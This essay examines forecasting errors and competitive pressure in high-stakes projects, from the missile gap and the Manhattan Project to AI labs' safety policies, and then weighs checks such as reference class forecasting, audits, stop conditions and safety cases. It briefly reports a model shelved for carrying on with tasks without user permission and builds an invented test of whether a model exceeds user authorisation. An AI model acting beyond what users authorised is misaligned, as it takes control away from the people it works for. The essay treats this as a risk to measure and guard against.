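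In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The following year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. American Heritage notes that the United States was ahead.

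US intelligence agencies had little direct evidence about Soviet missiles in the 1950s, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were mass-producing them. The estimate of 500 missiles mainly described what the Soviets could build if they made it a priority, but many people treated it as a forecast of what they would build.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) reports that the government sidelined dissent from the Army and Navy and kept the true figures secret for years. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates, but the Army and Navy were competing with it for money and so had a motive to give low ones.

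Kennedy had a chance to check the claim during his campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* quotes an account by Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, of a briefing he gave Kennedy in July 1960. After hearing about the Soviet missiles, Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the race. Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department, so the briefing did not give Kennedy the comparison he needed to judge the gap.

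In February 1961, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, but the administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviets later expanded their own force, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American build-up may have encouraged them, but they had other reasons, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

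The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes later gaps that also turned out to be false. But Americans did not always overestimate their rival. Wohlstetter (1974) examined 51 predictions by two defence secretaries about Soviet deployments that had not visibly begun, and found that after the missile gap, officials regularly underestimated future Soviet forces. A developer that learnt from the missile gap to dismiss every report of a rival's progress could therefore be just as wrong.

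### The German bomb

The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb had better reasons for their fear. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany began a uranium project the next year. It would have been so disastrous for Nazi Germany alone to have the bomb that even a modest chance of it could justify starting the Manhattan Project. Germany decided against a full-scale effort in 1942, but the Allies did not know this.

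The Allies eventually tested their forecast. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to investigate German science, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far behind. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project because of the German threat, left Los Alamos the next month, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

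American leaders had other reasons to continue, above all the war with Japan. Those reasons may have been sufficient, but they weren't why Rotblat and many others had joined. By late 1944 the government had built enormous factories and was months away from a working bomb, and people tend to escalate their commitment when they have invested heavily and are close to finishing. A developer that goes ahead because of a rival should therefore decide in advance what it will do if the rival turns out to be far behind.

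The project also helped a later rival. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of an American design that spies had passed to Moscow. If the United States had stopped, the Soviets would probably have taken longer to build one.

### A mathematical model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition to build AI reduces safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another, from 0 (they don't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

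Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. These effects balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

up to the maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity grows. It rises with *µ*, because when teams differ greatly in capability, cutting precautions does less to change who wins.

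Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

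Knowledge of rivals' capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows its rival is close has to take more risk to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity (*e*). If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the team accepts an 80% chance of disaster. With the same enmity and a lead of 1 or more, it takes every precaution.

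The model deals with accurate knowledge, but the same reasoning can be applied to a false forecast. If a team had a lead of 1 and wrongly believed it was 0.2, it would accept an 80% chance of disaster to beat a rival that posed no threat. Learning the truth would make that team safer, although Armstrong and colleagues are right that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

The model simplifies a lot by assuming that teams choose their safety level only once and can't make agreements, and that the first to finish wins everything. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race over several rounds also responded to their rivals. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and their choices depended on what their opponent had just done. The players were not running AI companies, so the experiment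 can't show how large the effect would be in a real race.

### Why leaders may be afraid to stop

A leader may hesitate to cancel a project even after discovering that a rival is far behind or that the project is too dangerous. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *The Culture of Overconfidence*, use game theory to explain why. In their model, a leader who cares about her reputation privately receives bad but inconclusive news about a project. If she continues, everyone will eventually learn whether the project was a good idea, but if she cancels, the public learns only that the news was bad enough to make her stop and has to guess how bad it was.

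Suppose a leader's private estimate of her project's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the public thinks she cancels whenever it is below 50%, people will assume that a cancelled project had a 25% chance on average. If they think she is so overconfident that she cancels only below 20%, they will assume 10%. Cancelling at 40% therefore makes her look more foolish if the public expects her to be overconfident. Bhaskar and Thomas show that she may then carry on to protect her reputation, even if she isn't overconfident.

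Their model has one leader and no rivals, so applying it to an AI race is an extrapolation. Investors also don't always punish a leader for stopping. The World Economic Forum's *The curse of overconfidence* notes that Texas Instruments' share price rose 22% when it gave up making home computers.

### How Anthropic uses the argument

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It removed that promise in February 2026. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the new version required a pause only if Anthropic was leading the field and there was a material risk of catastrophe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* adds that the company introduced published safety goals, on which it would grade itself.

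The change made Anthropic's decision to pause depend on its view of its rivals. One argument for this is that if the most careful developer stops while others continue, a less careful one may win. But if four developers are level and all follow the same rule, none is leading, so none has to pause, even if all four believe their models could cause a catastrophe. The rule also gives a company that wants to continue a reason to believe that its rivals are close.

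Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had commented "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord on AI that September. The comment sums up the third premise. A company in second place can't set the industry's pace, but it can still test its models, publish its research and refuse to release something dangerous.

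Anthropic's prospectus puts more emphasis on the commercial cost of falling behind. In it, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Mowshowitz reads the document as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone, except by admitting outside evaluators. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. That is good evidence that falling behind would hurt Anthropic's shareholders, but it doesn't show that the world would be worse off.

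Anthropic has sometimes held back anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Dario Amodei said the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic was willing to lose ground to rivals for safety, at least while it was ahead.

### Slowing down together

The rival argument compares going ahead with stopping alone, and leaves out the option of rivals slowing down too. In June 2026 Anthropic recommended that the world keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus three days earlier.

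Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, calling on the industry to slow down. According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, he argued that AI's abilities were growing faster than developers' understanding of how to control them, largely because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the recent hacking incidents could be a sign of worse to come. He promised outside evaluators the same access to models that Anthropic's employees had, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also proposed regulation and, until it arrived, voluntary co-operation between developers. They would need a waiver from the American government, since competition law can forbid rivals to agree to hold back their products.

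The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined the call for a slowdown, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. If they meant it, each was racing partly against people who would also have preferred to slow down. But a public statement is easy to make, and each company would gain if the others slowed down and it did not.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this temptation. Companies can see a rival's new abilities only after it deploys them, so a company that breaks an agreement can build up a lead before anyone responds. If it gains a month's lead for every month it cheats, a six-month delay before discovery gives it a six-month lead. A shorter delay makes cheating less tempting. Knowledge of rivals' abilities can therefore help developers keep an agreement, although it makes an uncontrolled race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues'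 model. Evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay if they were allowed to tell the other companies what they found.

The companies' beliefs about risk also matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race indefinitely only when the risk of disaster is low. A company that underestimates the risk may therefore keep racing when a better-informed one would stop. As with the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic company could determine how fast all of them move.

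In November, Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei also wanted Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

One objection to such a law is that Congress can't bind developers in other countries. Moonshot, a Chinese company, already offers a downloadable model at half the price of Anthropic's flagship. If such models are four months behind, a single delay of two to three months would not let them overtake the leaders, but it would use up most of the lead, and repeated delays could eliminate it. The danger is smaller if the followers depend on copying the leaders, because they would then slow down as well.

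A slowdown would also postpone AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he entered the field because he hoped it would speed up the search for medical treatments. If he is right about what AI can do, some patients will die waiting for drugs that a faster industry would have found. Supporters of a slowdown have to show that the delay would reduce the risk of disaster enough to justify this harm. Showing that the risk is large isn't enough, because developers might use the extra months for something other than safety.

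Tech Trenches dismisses Anthropic's calls for caution as marketing and notes that the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Anthropic may well benefit from looking responsible, but this doesn't make its warnings false. Tech Trenches' more serious complaint is that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see when training begins. If rivals can't tell whether Anthropic has slowed down, they have little reason to do the same.

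## Which checks improve forecasts or stop bad commitments?

Anthropic's delay would have been easier to check if the company had published its original training date. Writing a forecast date down where others can see it is one of the simplest checks. Some checks make forecasts more accurate, while others limit how much an organisation can lose by believing a bad one. Governments and companies have used most of these checks for years, but researchers have tested only a few in proper trials, and hardly any at AI developers.

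### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster lists similar past projects and works out how far each one's final cost exceeded its forecast. She then raises the new forecast by enough to have covered the overrun on a chosen share of those projects.

Suppose a hospital expects a new records system to cost £20 million. It finds ten hospitals that bought similar systems and divides each final cost by the forecast at approval. The ratios, from lowest to highest, are 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.30, 1.40, 1.60, 2.10 and 3.50. The median is 1.25, so the hospital has about an even chance of paying no more than £25 million. Eight of the ten ratios are 1.60 or below, so to be about 80% sure of having enough, it should set aside £32 million. It should also ask whether it could survive a repeat of the worst case, which would cost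 £70 million.

The British government began using the method for transport projects in 2004. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Flyvbjerg describes an early case, a tram line in Edinburgh with a basic estimate of £255 million. Based on past rail projects, the budget needed to be £357 million (40% more) for an even chance of covering the cost, or £400 million (57% more) for an 80% chance. The city eventually built a line from parts of this route and another. It opened in 2014 and cost about £776 million, over 40% more than the £545 million available. Using the method early on didn't protect the city from a large overrun, though one bad result can't show that the method doesn't work.

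Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested reference class forecasting more broadly in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016). They compared it with standard techniques on records of real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. But they could not show what happens when promoters know that someone will adjust their figures.

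The hardest step is deciding which projects count as similar. If the hospital compared its project with all large public IT projects instead of hospital systems, its 80% figure might be £45 million rather than £32 million. The choice doesn't matter if the system is worth £60 million, because the hospital should go ahead either way. But if it is worth £40 million, the hospital should find out more before it signs.

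Something new may have no close precedents, but a developer whose model is more capable than any before it can still count how many of its last ten releases it had to withdraw or urgently repair within a month. Counting won't help it foresee a new kind of failure, but anyone who forecasts a smooth release should be able to explain why this one will go better than the others.

A promoter can evade reference class forecasting by leaving the worst projects off the list of past projects used for comparison, or by cutting the original estimate to offset the increase the method adds. The method is therefore a better remedy for the inside view than for strategic misrepresentation. Evasion is harder if someone outside the project chooses the list before seeing the estimate.

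### Pre-mortems

A pre-mortem is meant to bring out doubts that people have kept to themselves. The psychologist Gary Klein explains how to run one in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Shortly before a team commits to a plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly. They spend a few minutes writing down the reasons, then take turns reading them out. Because everyone has been asked to find problems, people can raise them without looking like troublemakers.

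The evidence that pre-mortems improve forecasts is thin. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people think of more reasons for an event when they imagine that it has definitely happened. They counted the reasons but did not test whether the reasons were correct. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins later asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a pre-mortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed and explained why, lost more confidence in it than those who criticised it in other ways. This was an improvement only if the plan deserved less confidence, which the experiment could not establish.

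A pre-mortem would probably not have saved Challenger, because managers had already heard the engineers' reasons for delaying the launch when they overruled them. A pre-mortem can also fail because the team lists only harmless problems, or lists serious ones and changes nothing. The leader should at least record what the team will do about each serious problem, even if the decision is to accept the risk.

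### Company prediction markets

In a company prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if something happens. For example, a contract might pay £1 if a product ships by June. If it trades at 30p, the traders as a group think the product has about a 30% chance of shipping by then. Leaders can see the price directly, so employees' doubts don't have to pass through several managers to reach them.

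In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes fuel, chemicals and building materials. The published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) doesn't name Koch. Google let all its employees trade and gave away $10,000 in prizes each quarter. Ford limited trading to relevant departments. Koch invited 58 people and offered the best traders recognition but no money.

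Ford already employed experts to forecast its weekly sales. Over 78 forecasts covering six models, the prediction market's mean squared error was about 26% lower than the experts', so its typical error was about 14% smaller. With so few forecasts, the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.10). The market's mean squared error was 27% lower than that of the company's experts at Google, and 8% to 9% lower at Koch. Those differences are statistically clear, but these experts made their estimates only to help set up the markets and may have taken less care than Ford's.

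Traders in Google's prediction market were especially over-optimistic about whether projects would finish on time. On average, contracts on the good outcome were priced about 24 percentage points too high, so a price implying an 80% chance meant a true chance of roughly 56%. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that people working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on good outcomes. More experienced traders bet against the market's errors, and the overall optimistic bias in prices had faded by the end of the study.

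Prices in an internal prediction market can change what leaders do. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and traders in its market expected it to fail again. The company then changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter.

More often, managers ignored the prices. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes Google's second market, which he launched in 2020 and offered to the teams whose forecasts determined how many computers and how much power and land the company bought for its data centres. Most of their managers accepted that a market would be more accurate, but Google rewarded them for other things, such as making the forecasting process transparent and easy to adjust. A vice-president at Waymo, the self-driving car company, told Schwarz that sharing safety forecasts would help divisions communicate, but that his own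 division wanted to restrict them.

A company can also avoid scrutiny from a prediction market by keeping awkward or secret questions off it. Even when such questions are allowed, these markets forecast rare disasters poorly, because traders seldom learn whether they were right. And if leaders cancel a launch because the market price implies a low chance of success, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

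### Scored forecasts and training

An organisation can score its forecasts without running a market. Forecasters write down a probability and a date, somebody else records what happened, and the forecasters see their Brier scores. This addresses overprecision directly and prevents people from reinterpreting a vague prediction later.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, also tested whether training helps. It competed in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned some of its volunteers to less than an hour of training, which taught them to start from a reference class, among other techniques. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues report that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters' in each of four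 years. The project measured the benefit over a much longer period than Friedman, who tested his two-minute exercise on security officials in a single session.

The researchers scored both groups, so this comparison measures the effect of training, not of scoring. The volunteers also had no stake in the events they predicted, whereas a division whose budget depends on its forecast has a reason to ignore its training.

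A division can improve its average forecasting score by adding easy questions. Suppose it makes 90 trivial forecasts at 99%, and all come true. It also makes ten important ones at 90%, and only six come true. Its average Brier score is about 0.03, which looks excellent, but its score on the important forecasts is 0.33, worse than if it had answered 50% every time. Someone outside the division should therefore choose the questions and score the important ones separately.

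Leaders may object that honest probabilities will demoralise their staff. Moore and Bazerman describe an experiment in which researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that they had done very well on a mathematics test and told others that they had done badly. The two groups then did about equally well on a second test, but observers who knew the feedback was random still bet on the confident group. Confidence may help with longer tasks that require persistence, but leaders probably overrate its benefits.

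### Committing in stages

Even accurate forecasters are sometimes wrong, so an organisation should also limit what it stakes on a forecast. One way is to release money in stages and require a test before each new payment.

Suppose a company funds ten projects at £100 million each, and six are going to fail. If it pays everything at the start, it loses £600 million on the failures. If it pays each project £10 million, then £30 million, then £60 million, and discovers three of the failures after the first payment and the other three after the second, it loses £150 million.

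Investors in young companies often invest in stages. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995), Paul Gompers examined 794 young companies and found that investors checked more often on those with fewer physical assets to sell if they failed. This shows that people with money at risk think staging is worth the trouble, but it doesn't prove that staging raises their returns.

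Committing in stages also helped OpenAI find failures that its earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company allowed limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, paused access when these failures appeared, wrote new tests and then restored limited access. In August 2026, OpenAI used smaller training runs to test its safeguards while its largest run was on hold. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review before staff could use a model outside research, and another before release to customers.

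Passing an early stage gives false comfort if that stage can't expose the main risk. A small model may pass every test because it lacks an ability that the large one will have. Staging also encourages escalation, because at each review the leader has spent more money that they would regret wasting.

### Stop conditions written in advance

Leaders can resist adding to a failing commitment by deciding beforehand what would make them stop. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that students put less money into a failing product if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course. They also invested less if they expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than on how it turned out.

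Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for plans about AI. For example, an organisation that expects slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers' policies included conditions for halting development if safeguards proved insufficient.

An organisation can evade a stop condition by waiving or rewriting it. NASA waived its restriction on shuttle launches for six flights in a row, and Anthropic removed its promise to pause. A condition is harder to evade if only someone outside the project can change it.

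Staff may also be slow to apply the condition. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In the September incident, OpenAI apparently took far longer than that to stop the run.

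OpenAI then proposed that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. That would not have helped in September, because someone responded to the alert within minutes. A safer rule would stop the run as soon as the alert sounded and restart it only after staff showed that the alert was false. This would interrupt training more often, so it would be practical only if false alarms were fairly rare.

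### Reviewers who don't answer to the project's head

Since 2000, Norway has required outside consultants to review the cost estimates of large state projects before parliament approves the money. In *Investing for Impact* (2013), Knut Samset and Gro Holst Volden found that about four-fifths of the first 40 completed projects stayed within budget. The government generally sets these budgets at a level that 85% of projects should stay within, so the result suggests that the estimates were reasonably well calibrated. But the projects may have stayed within budget partly because the budgets were generous, and without a similar group of unreviewed projects, nobody can say how much the review helped.

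A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of making reviewers independent. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed the system for a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Their *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to claim falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and that the factories reduced their pollution.

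The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. But the trial does show that a company's payments can distort an audit even when the auditor is a separate firm.

### Outside evaluators at AI developers

If Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators the access they promised, the evaluators could find out what engineers thought before their managers summarised it.

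METR's unpaid examination of Anthropic, done with inside access, led to a higher estimate of the speedup than the company had published. But METR could not stop a training run, and it needed Anthropic's co-operation to see anything. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften a harsh conclusion even if the company isn't paying. A contract that guaranteed access for several years would reduce this pressure.

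### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The person writing one starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not affect outside computers", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Here, the writer might have to show that the model can't reach the internet and that staff would stop it in time if it did. Reviewers can then challenge each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using such arguments when deciding whether to develop a model, as well as whether to release it.

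In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines did not cover model releases.

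IT之家 reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each document, and that any of them could veto the run. The veto gives the safety case more power to stop a decision than most other checks on AI developers. If three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a serious flaw and examine the evidence independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same summary, they may all miss it half the time. They also all work for the company, which pays for the review, so the process alone would leave the safety forecast unverified.

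A safety case can also become a way to justify a decision that people have already made. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for years must be safe. A developer can guard against this by paying a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous and showing both arguments to the reviewers.

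OpenAI later suggested extending the idea to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed level of ability. OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, which is closely related to loss and measures how well a model predicts text. But outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity scores, because they come from tests on its own private code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

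### Internal and external audits

Developers already have internal bodies that review risk. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the councils that approve Google DeepMind's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Internal auditors could test whether such bodies do their job.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal auditors who would report directly to the board and could have access to staff interviews, incident records, test results and computer logs. They could trace a forecast in a board paper back to the engineers who made it, which would expose uncertainty absorption. The company would pay them, and they could not stop a release themselves, but the board could act on their report.

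Gomez and colleagues warn that giving auditors access to technical secrets increases the risk of a leak, and that employing them in-house may make them less independent. They also cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who visited once a year would miss most releases. A board can also limit what its auditors find by approving a narrow audit plan.

From 2028, Illinois will require audits of frontier developers. The main advantage of a legal requirement is that a developer can't cancel the audit when it expects bad news. But audits usually examine what a company has already done, so they don't delay a release unless a regulator also has the power to delay it. Companies usually pay for these audits. If developers can also choose their auditors, they will have the same influence over them as Gujarat's factories had over theirs.

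The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies had signed it, and that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor can see only what a company agrees to show, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a safety standards body by early 2027. Shared standards would make audits easier to compare, but the companies should not write them alone.

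### A written forecast for a model release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it carried on with tasks without asking the user's permission. In this invented example, another developer wants to forecast whether its own model will do the same. Six of the developer's last eight models would have passed the test below, which gives an outside view of 75%. The new model has done better than those eight in internal tests, so the head of deployment raises her forecast to 85%.

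| Part of the forecast | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a limited release to 200 business customers, the model will exceed what the user authorised in no more than 5 of 5,000 tasks. |
| Probability | 85% |
| Date | Forecast recorded on 1 March 2027; limited release from 8 to 21 March; result due on 31 March. |
| Test | An outside evaluator chooses the 5,000 tasks at random and judges them by rules written before the release. The evaluator's fee does not depend on the result. |
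| Owner | The head of deployment, by name. The board's safety committee appoints the evaluator and receives the result directly. |
| Action if it fails | The company withdraws the model from all 200 customers within 24 hours and cancels the general release planned for 12 April. Only the board committee can approve another attempt, with a new forecast and new tasks. |

A model that exceeds its authority once in 2,000 tasks would pass this test about 96% of the time, while one that does so once in 500 would pass about 7% of the time. Rarer and more dangerous failures would need separate forecasts and tests, because 5,000 tasks are too few to reveal them reliably.

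If the evaluator finds nine violations, the company withdraws the model, even though the head of deployment may still be well calibrated. An 85% forecast should be wrong about one time in seven.
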